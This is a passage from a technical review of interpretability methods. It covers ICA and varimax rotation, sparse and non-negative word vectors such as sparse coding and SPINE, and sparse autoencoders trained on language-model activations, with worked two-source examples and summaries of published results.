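0.707 × legal − 0.707 × French

The sources now write along the perpendicular directions (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), so a 45-degree rotation, with a change of sign if necessary, separates them exactly. We can identify this rotation by the kurtosis on each axis, which doubles from 47.5 to 95.

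### Reading directions and writing directions

Translating the result back into the original space gives two different pairs of directions. The sources write along *a* and *b*. To read their values from an activation, one has to take its dot product with (1, −0.75) for the legal source and with (0, 1.25) for the French source. These vectors are the rows of the inverse of *A*. An activation produced by the two sources is

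(legal + 0.6 × French, 0.8 × French)

Its dot product with (1, −0.75) is legal + 0.6 × French − 0.6 × French, which leaves only the legal source. The French terms cancel because this reading direction is at right angles to *b*. It is 37 degrees from *a*, the direction along which the legal source writes.

Confusing the two pairs causes errors in both measuring and steering. If a researcher projects activations on *b* to measure how French a text is, the result is French + 0.6 × legal, so English contracts look partly French. If the researcher adds (1, −0.75) to an activation to make the text more legal, the legal source rises by 1.56, but the French source also falls by 0.94. Adding *a* raises the legal source by 1 and leaves the French source unchanged. Anyone naming a direction therefore needs to specify whether it detects the property or adds it, because the two directions coincide only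 when the sources write at right angles.

### Where the guarantee runs out

ICA returns at most as many components as the space has dimensions, because a rotation can't create extra axes. If a model stores five features in two dimensions, as in the superposition example, ICA can return only two directions. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001) treat the case of more sources than measurements in a separate chapter of *Independent Component Analysis*, in a part they call more speculative.

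Independence is also a strong assumption. ICA usually forces its components to be uncorrelated. If the legal texts in a collection are often French, so that the legal and French sources have a correlation of 0.5, no pair of uncorrelated components can match both. Oblique rotation, a method from factor analysis, partly solves this by allowing factors to be correlated. Browne notes that a usable computer method for oblique rotation took longer than varimax to become widely accepted.

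Topics in documents are another example. In the standard topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, each document's topic shares sum to 1, so a larger share for one topic means less for the rest. Rohe and Zeng show that varimax can still recover the topics if document lengths vary enough, because the amounts of each topic, unlike the shares, can then be independent. If each item belongs to exactly one group, the factors are again dependent, but skipping the centring step solves the problem. No item has a nonzero entry in more than one group's column, so the columns are at right angles before centring but not after it.

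Tokens from the same document also violate the condition that rows are independent, but this probably matters less than dependence between features, because it mainly reduces the effective amount of data. Properties of text often occur together, so features are likely to be dependent. ICA still returns strongly non-Gaussian directions in that case. They may be worth naming, but the theory no longer guarantees that they are the sources.

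The mixing must also be linear. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) simulated measurements that each depended on a single hidden variable. PCA with varimax recovered the hidden variables with correlations of at least 0.95 when the dependence was linear, but failed when it was nonlinear. In the fully linear simulations the random variation was Gaussian, so varimax probably succeeded because of sparse loadings rather than sparse scores. There is no obvious reason to expect the loadings of activation entries to be as sparse.

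Finally, ICA can't determine the sign or order of the components. For a sparse feature, the sign is easy to settle by making the long tail positive, as Rohe and Zeng did. Because the components have no order, there is no equivalent of PC1, and researchers who compare two runs must first match their components.

### A test for preferred directions in CLIP

A rotation algorithm always returns some axes, even for pure noise, so it helps to check first whether the data have any preferred directions. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) test for this in CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. They compute the singular vectors of a table of image vectors, which gives each image a row of scores. They then apply a different random rotation to each row, which preserves its length but destroys any direction the rows share.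 To get a *p*-value, they compare the real scores with many of these scrambled copies on two measures, the average absolute kurtosis and the highest *V* that any rotation can achieve.

Photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, differed clearly from their scrambled copies on both measures. Images of random noise did not (*p* = 0.62 and 0.81), so CLIP doesn't produce this structure for every input. The result shows that some axes are special, but people may not have words for them.

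Zhao and colleagues then used varimax to extract 50 directions and found the captions that scored highest on each. They show two of these directions, one hand-picked and one random. The captions for the hand-picked direction all describe butterflies feeding, while those for its raw SVD counterpart include a rain barrel and a room divider. The random direction is less convincing. Its captions mention drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and screwdrivers, and those for its raw SVD counterpart also mention drumsticks, along with popsicles and bristles. Two examples are too few to show how often rotation helps.

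The method also keeps its concept directions at right angles, because Zhao and colleagues consider such a dictionary easier to interpret. It would therefore make the same compromise that unwhitened varimax makes with the legal and French sources.

A practical test used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. Removing the directions associated with backgrounds raised CLIP's accuracy on the worst-performing group from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the vectors from all 50 directions gave only 39.0%, so the gain came from the removal. However, Zhao and colleagues don't report results for the same test with unrotated SVD directions, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to varimax.

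## What did sparse and rotated word vectors achieve?

Researchers tried sparsity and rotation on word vectors years before they tried them on language models. Several groups checked the results with human judges, mostly using word intrusion, in which a judge tries to spot the word that doesn't belong among a dimension's top words. Both changes made dimensions easier to interpret. The size of the improvement is harder to establish, because the groups chose their dimensions and judges differently, and one influential study of rotation used no judges.

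### Why it helps to add without subtracting

Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table by a product of two smaller ones, as truncated SVD does, but allows no negative entries in either. *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999) compared it with PCA on 2,429 photographs of faces, extracting 49 factors with each method. Some of the PCA factors look like distorted whole faces. PCA rebuilds a face by adding some factors and subtracting others, so much of what one factor contributes is cancelled by another. Non-negative factors can't cancel, so if a factor contains a moustache, every face rebuilt with it gets a moustache. The method therefore produced factors that were parts of faces, such as mouths and noses, and rebuilt each face from only some of them.

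Lee and Seung also extracted 200 factors from the word counts of encyclopedia articles. The article on the US Constitution combined a factor containing "supreme" and "court" with another containing "president" and "congress". The word "lead" had a high weight in two factors, one with "metal" and "copper" and one with "person" and "rules".

In the two-source example, non-negativity fixes one axis but only narrows the choice of the other. Suppose the amounts of legal and French content are never negative. Every activation then lies between the legal direction (1, 0) and the French direction (0.6, 0.8). PC2 can't be a factor because it is proportional to (1, −2), which has a negative entry. One factor has to be the legal direction, because non-negative factors can't add up to an English contract at (1, 0) unless one of them points that way. But the other factor could lie anywhere between (0.6,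 0.8) and (0, 1), and the two factors would still reconstruct the data exactly.

A preference for sparsity decides between the two candidates for the second factor. A French recipe of strength 1 is at (0.6, 0.8). If the second factor is (0, 1), representing the recipe takes 0.6 of the first factor and 0.8 of the second, a total of 1.4. If the second factor is the true French direction, it takes 0 of the first and 1 of the second, a total of 1. A penalty on the total therefore selects the true direction.

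Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, built sparse, non-negative word vectors from a table of how often words occur together. There is also a psychological argument for these constraints. Subramanian and colleagues point to studies in which people listing the properties of a concept named a few that it has and seldom any that it lacks. For example, somebody describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges, but not that it lacks the Statue of Liberty.

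### Sparse coding and three judges

Faruqui and colleagues started from existing word vectors, so they didn't need the original text. Their method, sparse coding, looks for a dictionary *D* and a new vector *a*ᵢ for each word that minimise

Σᵢ ( ‖*x*ᵢ − *Da*ᵢ‖² + λ‖*a*ᵢ‖₁ ) + τ‖*D*‖²

Here *x*ᵢ is the word's original vector, and the columns of *D* are the dictionary's directions. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the new entries and pushes most of them to zero. The third penalizes long dictionary directions, because otherwise the method could reduce the second term by making the entries tiny and the directions very long.

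For GloVe, the new vectors had 3,000 dimensions instead of 300, and 91% of their entries were zero. A typical word therefore still had about 270 non-zero entries, only slightly fewer than before. But the average dimension was now active on only 9% of words, compared with almost every word in the original vectors.

Faruqui and colleagues ran the intrusion test on four sets of word vectors. They took the 25 highest-variance dimensions from each set, before and after the transformation, which made 100 questions per condition. Three judges answered all of them. Their average accuracy rose from 57% to 71%, and each judge improved. The paper's text describes this as a rise in agreement between the judges, but its table shows that the figures are accuracies. Agreement rose from 70% to 77%, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose from 0.40 to 0.45.

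The new vectors in this test could have negative entries, so the improvement didn't depend on non-negativity. Not every dimension was coherent. Of the five that the paper displays, one has the top words "fracture, breathing, wound, tissue, relief", which suggest injury, but another has "stadium, belt, championship, toll, ride, coach".

### SPINE and the crowd workers

Subramanian and colleagues replaced sparse coding with a small neural network, SPINE, which is an early sparse autoencoder. It turns a 300-dimensional word vector into 1,000 hidden units with values between 0 and 1, then rebuilds the original vector from them. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

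- The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors.
- The average sparsity loss is Σₕ max(0, ρₕ − 0.15)², where ρₕ is the average value of unit *h* over the vocabulary. It penalises any unit whose average exceeds 0.15.
- The partial sparsity loss adds up *z*(1 − *z*) over all the units for each word, where *z* is a unit's value, and averages over words. It is zero only if every unit is fully on or fully off.

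The last loss, partial sparsity, penalizes dense units that satisfy the average sparsity loss. A unit with an average activation of 0.15 could be at 1 on 15% of words and 0 on the rest, or at 0.15 on all of them. The penalty is 0.13 per word in the second case and zero in the first. Adding this loss made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec at a similar reconstruction error.

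For the intrusion test, Subramanian and colleagues randomly sampled 300 dimensions for each method and asked three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each question. They used the majority answer, or a random choice if all three disagreed. They also ran Faruqui and colleagues' method with 1,000 dimensions.

| Starting vectors | Original | Sparse coding | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
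| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The original GloVe vectors scored so close to the 20% expected from guessing that chance could explain the difference. With SPINE, all three workers gave the same answer on nearly half the questions, compared with about a fifth for the original vectors.

Sparse coding and the dense vectors both scored far lower here than in the original study, where they reached 71% and 57%. The sampled dimensions were probably harder than the high-variance ones, and the crowd workers may have been less careful. The improvements from sparse coding are easier to compare, at 5 points for GloVe and 16 for word2vec, against 14 in the original study. Accuracy on a word intrusion test is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from the same test.

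SPINE's lead over sparse coding is large, but the comparison somewhat favours SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE on an automatic measure of whether a dimension's top words belong together, which is close to what the intrusion test measures. They ran sparse coding with its recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for performance on word similarity. They also gave it only a third as many dimensions as Faruqui and colleagues had used for GloVe and word2vec.

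### Dimensions that come with names

Neither method produces names, so someone still has to read the top words for each dimension and think of a name. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, tried to avoid this step by building the dictionary from the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words. Each dimension then has a word as its label, and each word becomes a weighted sum of other words. "Carbon", for example, is 0.79 × "nitrogen" plus 0.30 × "fossil" plus smaller amounts of "wood", "global", "greenhouse" and others.

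In early experiments, each dictionary word carried some grammatical information along with its meaning. Templeton therefore added 11 grammatical directions, such as the average of all nouns, and removed them from the other dictionary vectors. Every word gets a value on each of these directions, with no sparsity penalty, so they are dense by design. They have clear names because Templeton built them from known categories.

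Labels taken from the dictionary can still mislead. In a classifier of film reviews, the dimension labeled "shall" was a sign of a positive review, which is hard to explain from the label alone. The dimension's top words are "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so Templeton reads it as a formal, archaic tone. Finding this better name took the same inspection that a learned dimension requires.

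### Rotation without human judges

In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) kept all 300 dimensions of their word vectors and only rotated the axes. They used a family of criteria from factor analysis that includes varimax. Each criterion penalises both words with large values on several dimensions and dimensions with large values on many words, and a parameter κ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two penalties. Values of κ near 0, which put almost all the weight on the first penalty, gave the best results, partly because the table had 306,491 words and only 300 dimensions.

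One of five random dimensions of the original skip-gram vectors (a version of word2vec) had the top words "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic". Five random dimensions after rotation included one with "paintings, portraits, painting, drawings, painter" and another with "that, which, when, where, but". The top words in these examples are much more clearly related after rotation, though five dimensions are a small sample.

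Park and colleagues considered human judges impractical for a larger test, so they divided the average distance between the intruder and the top five words by the average distance among those five. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is, on average, no further from the top words than they are from each other. For skip-gram, the ratio rose from 1.26 to 1.48 with varimax and to 1.60 with the best rotation. For GloVe, varimax was the best rotation and raised the ratio from 1.10 to 1.29. Zobnin's theorem doesn't rule out such a gain, because it covers a different kind of measure.

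However, the sparse vectors scored 1.09 for skip-gram and 1.05 for GloVe, below the original vectors. This conflicts with both studies that used human judges. One possible reason is that Park and colleagues measured the distances between words using each method's own vectors. Sparse vectors may all be about equally far apart, which would keep the ratio near 1 even if the top words were coherent. Rotation doesn't change distances, so the comparison between rotated and original vectors is more reliable, but the measure is poor evidence that rotation beats sparsity.

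### One readable end

Rotated dimensions can have readable words at either end. Park and colleagues found that the positive and negative ends had similar ratios on average, but within a dimension, a higher ratio at one end usually went with a lower ratio at the other. The more readable end tended to have larger values. Choosing that end for every dimension raised the ratio of the best rotation from 1.60 to 2.44. In some dimensions, the two ends held words that often follow one another, such as "depends" and "rely" at one end and "on" and "upon" at the other.

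Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, found the same asymmetry with ICA, this time with human judges. They trained 512-dimensional word2vec vectors on a billion words, mostly news and parliamentary proceedings, and extracted 512 independent components. They assigned each word to the component on which it had its largest absolute value. On roughly 360 components, more than 70% of the assigned words fell on the same side of zero. The other components had few assigned words, scattered over both sides, and Musil and Mareček suspect that these components are mostly noise.

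Three annotators then took the intrusion test for both ends of every dimension, with 1,024 questions for each set of vectors. They found the intruder 42% of the time for ICA and 31% for word2vec. All three chose the correct word in 190 questions for ICA and 90 for word2vec. For word2vec, they agreed on a wrong word more often, in 120 questions, so annotators can agree because of a pattern unrelated to the dimension.

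The 42% is better than it looks because the ceiling is well below 100%. Musil and Mareček put it at about 50%, since they expected only one end of each component to be readable. Judges would also guess right on a fifth of the unreadable ends, so the ceiling is closer to 60%. If judges either see the pattern or guess at random, they saw it at about 27% of the ends for ICA and 14% for word2vec. If each component or dimension has at most one readable end, just over half of the ICA components and about a quarter of the word2vec dimensions would have one.

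Musil and Mareček repeated the test with the language model GPT-3.5 as the judge and drew the four words at random from the top 20. GPT-3.5 found 467 intruders for the ICA axes, 292 for word2vec's original axes and 274 for the PCA axes. The PCA axes were therefore slightly harder to interpret than the original, arbitrary axes, while ICA axes in the same space were much easier.

They also multiplied pairs of components, which tests whether a component's name holds beyond its own top words. In vectors trained on fiction, multiplying a component for sounds by one for animals gave "growl", "barking" and "purr" as the top words. These examples are hand-picked, but in them the product's top words were what the names would predict. Other components were coherent and very narrow, such as one for the surnames of famous people called David.

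### What rotation and sparsity cost

Park and colleagues tested rotated and sparse versions of the same skip-gram vectors on several tasks. The word similarity score is the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings. The analogy tasks involve finding the missing word in a pattern, such as "queen" in "man, woman, king, queen".

| Vectors | Dimensions | Word similarity | Analogies of meaning | Analogies of grammar |
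|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 0.374 | 66.8% | 65.2% |
| Varimax, axes at right angles | 300 | 0.374 | 66.8% | 65.2% |
| Varimax, oblique axes | 300 | 0.422 | 67.3% | 62.4% |
| Sparse | 3,000 | 0.390 | 64.0% | 59.4% |
| Sparse and non-negative | 3,000 | 0.384 | 56.6% | 48.0% |

An ordinary rotation doesn't lower accuracy on these tasks, because it preserves every angle between words. Oblique axes change the angles, which improved results on similarity but worsened them on grammar. Sparse vectors were less accurate on both kinds of analogy, and requiring non-negative entries reduced accuracy much further.

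Templeton's results help explain the loss. The original vectors solved 88% of analogies, and a sparse version with about 127 non-zero entries per word solved 50%. Converting the sparse vectors back into the original space restored the score to 83%, so they had kept most of the information, but adding and subtracting them directly worked less well. With 20 non-zero entries per word, the rebuilt vectors solved 33%, so that version had lost much of the information.

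Faruqui and colleagues' sparse vectors averaged 75.2 across one similarity task and six classification tasks, against 71.0 for the original vectors. Some of this gain may come from the extra dimensions, which give a simple classifier more features to use. SPINE scored lower than the original GloVe and word2vec vectors on word similarity, but on classification it beat GloVe on all six tasks and word2vec on only three.

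Adding units made SPINE's dimensions more coherent but less useful for other tasks, and performance on those tasks fell severely with 2,000 or more units. Subramanian and colleagues point out that in the extreme case of one unit per word, every dimension has a perfect name, but the vectors no longer show that any two words are related.

The methods also differ in training time and stability. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) reports that SPINE took about 70 times as much processor time as word2vec on the British National Corpus, although a quarter of the training might have been enough. In a comparison of ten runs of each method, usually more than 80% of a word's nearest neighbours changed between two runs of SPINE, compared with 38% to 50% for word2vec. Some of SPINE's instability comes from the word2vec vectors it starts with, but SPINE evidently adds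 to it. Musil and Mareček found that most ICA components had a close match in a second run, but they ran ICA twice on the same word vectors, which is an easier test.

### What a few top words can't show

A unit can meet SPINE's sparsity target and still be fully on for 15% of the vocabulary, or 2,250 of the 15,000 words in the training set. The intrusion test uses four of these words. Because SPINE caps every unit's activation at 1, many words may tie for the highest activation, which would make the choice of four arbitrary.

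As Şenel and colleagues point out, the test also classifies each dimension only as interpretable or not, without measuring how interpretable it is. Because the judge has to pick a word, a guess looks the same as a confident answer. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* therefore let annotators of French word vectors say when they were hesitating between two words, or when all the words seemed to belong together.

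A more basic limitation is that a word has the same vector in every sentence. In SPINE, "remote" has a high value on one dimension shared with "villages" and "huts" and on another shared with "button" and "keyboard", whether the sentence is about a village or a television. In a language model, the activation at "remote" depends on the preceding text, so a direction's name has to predict both which words activate it and in which contexts.

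Density also means something different for word vectors, where it is the share of the vocabulary on which a dimension is active, with every word counted once however common it is. Park and colleagues' dimension for "that, which, when, where, but" could be sparse by this measure, close to zero on nearly all of their 306,491 words, and still be dense in running text, active several times in an ordinary paragraph.

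## How do sparse autoencoders split up dense activations?

A sparse autoencoder for a language model works much like SPINE, but it rebuilds activations instead of word vectors. Its dictionary usually contains many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Rotation methods such as ICA and varimax return at most one direction per dimension, so if a model stores its features in superposition, these methods must miss or mix some of them.

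### Three sources in two dimensions

Suppose we add a third source to the legal and French ones. It measures how medical a text is and writes along *c* = (0, 1). The space has only two dimensions, so a rotation can't give all three sources their own axes.

Better reading directions don't solve the problem either. In the two-source example, a direction at right angles to *b* could read the legal source without interference. With three sources, that direction would also have to be at right angles to *c*, and no direction in a plane is at right angles to both. Every dot product that responds to the legal source therefore also responds to French or medical content.

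When several combinations of sources could produce the same activation, a sparsity penalty selects the one with the lowest total weight. The activation (0.6, 0.8) could come from a French recipe of strength 1, since *b* = (0.6, 0.8), or from an English contract for a medical trial, since 0.6*a* + 0.8*c* = (0.6, 0.8). The recipe has a total weight of 1 from one source, and the contract has a total weight of 1.4 from two, so the penalty selects the recipe.

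The sparsity penalty relies on sources being rare. If each source is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, tokens with only the French source are 99 times as common as tokens with only the legal and medical sources. If each is active on half of all tokens, the two cases are equally common, but the penalty still favours explaining an activation by the French source alone. The argument for a sparsity penalty is therefore much weaker for dense features than for rare ones.

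Finding the sparsest combination is computationally hard when there are thousands of directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for using a sparse autoencoder, which only approximates the answer. It can handle billions of activations, and they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself can't access. A sparse autoencoder is similar in structure to a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately, so it should be about as good as they are at reading features out of superposition.

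### One activation, step by step

The basic sparse autoencoder has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *u*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *v*

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

Here *x* is the activation, and *f* holds one number for each latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of *D* are the decoder directions, *x̂* is the reconstruction, and *u* and *v* are constant vectors called biases. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *u* and *v* to minimize the average loss. The last term, the L1 penalty, adds up the latents' values.

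Cunningham and colleagues set *E* equal to the transpose of *D*, so that each latent reads and writes along the same direction. They expected the two directions to be nearly the same anyway, and making them identical removed any doubt about which one to interpret. But a latent constrained this way can't match the legal source in the two-source example, whose reading direction was 37 degrees from its writing direction. Later designs usually let the two matrices differ.

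Suppose three latents read and write along *a*, *b* and *c*, and *v* is zero. For the French recipe at (0.6, 0.8), the dot products are 0.6, 1 and 0.8. Without an encoder bias, all three latents are active, and the reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6), twice as long as it should be. A bias of −0.8 on each latent changes the values to −0.2, 0.2 and 0. After ReLU, only the French latent is active, which is correct, but its value is 0.2 instead of 1, so the reconstruction is only (0.12, 0.16).

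Rescaling the French latent's encoder weights can fix this at only one strength. With five times the weight and a bias of −4, the latent has the correct value of 1 at strength 1, but its value is 2 at strength 1.2 and 0 at strength 0.8.

### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a general weakness of ReLU, which either leaves some latents active when they shouldn't be or makes the values of the active ones too small.

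The L1 penalty adds to the underestimation. If a single latent with activation *f* represents a source of strength *s*, its loss is (*s* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = *s* − λ/2. The penalty therefore shrinks correct activations as well as removing spurious ones. Training also has to limit the length of the decoder directions, for the same reason as in Faruqui and colleagues' sparse coding.

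Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 1, the French recipe keeps its dot product of 1 and the reconstruction is exact. But every token gets the same number of active latents, however simple or complex it is, so with *k* = 1 a French legal contract would lose one of its two sources.

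JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the others to zero. A threshold of 0.9 turns the dot products 0.6, 1 and 0.8 into 0, 1 and 0, which again gives an exact reconstruction. The loss penalises the number of active latents (L0) instead of their total value, and this number can vary from token to token.

The threshold is hard to train because moving it slightly changes nothing on almost any single token, so the usual gradient is zero. Across many tokens, however, raising it slightly turns off a few latents that were just above it. Turning off each one lowers the sparsity penalty by λ and changes the reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the balance between these effects from tokens where a latent's value lies within a narrow window around the threshold. If the reconstruction is otherwise perfect, losing a latent of value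 θ adds θ² to the error, so the two effects cancel when the threshold is the square root of λ.

"Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders" compares JumpReLU, TopK and Gated autoencoders, an earlier design, on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. At the same average number of active latents, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK and consistently better than Gated autoencoders. Randomly chosen latents from all three were similarly interpretable in human and automated evaluations. So the choice of method seems to affect reconstruction accuracy more than how easy the latents are to name.

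### Dictionary size and the number of active latents

Both a larger dictionary and more active latents per token reduce the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to autoencoders trained on GPT-4, with *n* latents of which *k* are active:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

An error of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation. With 131,072 latents and 32 active, the formula gives about 0.42. Allowing 128 active latents reduces this to 0.34. Expanding the dictionary to 16 million latents, still with 32 active, reduces it to 0.30. The second term doesn't depend on *n*, so with 32 active latents an error of about 0.20 would remain however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary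 can compress.

The same trade-off appears in a released autoencoder family for Gemma 2 2B. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one autoencoder with about 16,000 latents left 22.6% of the variance unexplained with 38 active latents per token, while another of the same size left 18.6% unexplained with 76 active.

A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better names. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for each point in the space, and so rebuild each activation from a single latent. This is the same extreme as SPINE with one unit per word.

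The evidence is mixed on whether allowing more active latents makes them harder to interpret. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that it made latents harder to explain with short token patterns. But *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect on auto-interpretation scores in Gemma 3 1B. The results may differ because of the measures used, since a latent that tracks a topic can have a good description in English without matching any fixed pattern of tokens.

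Dictionary size also affects how specific the names are. Bricken and colleagues looked for latents specific to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. They found one in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in a dictionary of 16,384. Another dictionary had more than a hundred latents that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts. They call this feature splitting. They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would reach an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries merge these features into broader ones.

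Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence against a single correct level of detail. When they varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, without the bend we might expect once the dictionary had found the true features. They thought confirming this would take many more experiments.

### The first comparison with PCA and ICA

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues ran the first direct comparison between sparse autoencoders and older methods of decomposing language-model activations. They trained each autoencoder on between 5 and 50 million activations from the Pythia models. In the main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, or 1,024 latents for Pythia-70M.

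They computed auto-interpretation scores for 150 features from each of five methods: the sparse autoencoder, PCA, ICA, random directions and the individual entries of the activation vector, often called neurons. GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature from five text fragments that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones.

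The autoencoder's features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. ICA, the best alternative, scored about as well as the autoencoder at layer 4, and in the last layer the autoencoder had almost no advantage over any of them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may work less well in late layers, or that the scoring may be at fault. Features near the output may be easier to explain by the tokens they make more likely, but the judge saw only the text that activated them.

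The comparison could also be unfair to PCA and ICA simply because a bias keeps the autoencoder's latents inactive on most tokens, whereas a principal component is active on every token to one side of zero. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with versions of PCA and ICA that kept only the strongest few directions for each token, matching the average number of active latents in the autoencoder. Sparsity accounted for only a small part of the difference.

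They also scored the features on random fragments alone, since highly active fragments are easy to tell apart from random ones. All the scores fell significantly, but the autoencoder's features still scored higher than the others, especially in the early layers.

A larger dictionary doesn't seem to explain the better scores. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the space has dimensions scored similarly, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. ICA was slow to converge, so it was trained on about 4 million activations, fewer than PCA, and it's unclear how much of the gap a better-trained ICA could close.

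Sparsity, measured by kurtosis (how heavy-tailed a feature's activations are), also only weakly predicts which features are easy to describe. The correlation between a feature's kurtosis and its auto-interpretation score is 0.24 in the paper's text and 0.15 in its table. Even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

The dictionaries also lost a lot of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a rise from 25 to 40 is like choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25.

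### Changing who gets the snack

Auto-interpretation scores don't show whether the model uses a feature. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested whether a few features could account for how Pythia-410M completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The model should continue with "Bob".

They also ran the model on a version with a different recipient, such as Vanessa in place of Bob, and recorded the latents' values at layer 11. Then they returned to the original sentence and changed selected latents to the recorded values:

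*x*′ = *x* + Σⱼ (new valueⱼ − old valueⱼ) × *d*ⱼ

Here *d*ⱼ is the direction of latent *j*. Adding only the difference preserves the part of the activation that the autoencoder can't rebuild. An algorithm ranked the latents by how much each one helped move the model's predictions towards those for the Vanessa sentence, averaged over 50 examples. Cunningham and colleagues applied the same procedure to principal components.

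Sparse autoencoder features required fewer changes than principal components, and smaller changes in total, to bring the predictions equally close to the target. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so having more directions to choose from doesn't explain the gain on its own.

This experiment is better evidence that the directions affect the model's output than a high auto-interpretation score is, but it tested only one simple task and didn't include ICA. Even when every latent was changed, sparser dictionaries couldn't bring the predictions as close to the target, because they had lost more of the information. The experiment also doesn't show whether the latents can be named, since a small set of them might control the recipient even if nobody could describe any of them correctly.

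### Human ratings in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer so they could trace each feature's effect on the output more directly. They decomposed the activity of the 512 neurons in its MLP layer, rather than the residual stream, using 8 billion activations. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

One of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. His ratings reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the activating text and the effect on the output. He saw text from across each one's range of activity, not just the top examples, and rated each part of the range separately. His 412 ratings covered 162 latents and neurons. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where a score above 8 meant "quite interpretable". For the typical neuron,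 he couldn't form a hypothesis.

Latents also did better than neurons in automated tests. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote explanations of both and used them to predict activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for latents. In another test, it used the explanations to judge whether a latent or neuron would make a given token more likely. Its accuracy was 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

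These are large differences, but neurons are a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues didn't rate principal or independent components, so their results don't show how much of the gain requires a sparse autoencoder. They also left out 460 of the 4,096 latents, because 168 were never active and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million.

One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active, so the name "Arabic script" is accurate for high values but doubtful for low ones. The name is also too broad, because the latent doesn't activate on some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", which activate a second Arabic latent. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic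 is a small part.

### From one layer to GPT-4

In large dictionaries, many latents "die", meaning they stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were still alive. In their own experiments, up to 90% of latents died when they did nothing to prevent it. To keep more latents alive, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead latents to predict whatever the live ones had failed to reconstruct. With these changes, they trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of its latents were dead.

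Estimates of how much of the model such a dictionary captures depend heavily on the baseline. Bricken and colleagues compared the increase in loss from using reconstructions with the increase from setting the whole MLP layer to zero. By this measure, their main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss, and a larger one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%.

The 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on a similar measure. But Gao and colleagues argue that this measure overstates reconstruction quality for the residual stream, because setting the residual stream to zero damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They prefer to estimate how much training compute a model would need to match GPT-4's performance with the reconstructions, which was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to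 reach the same error.

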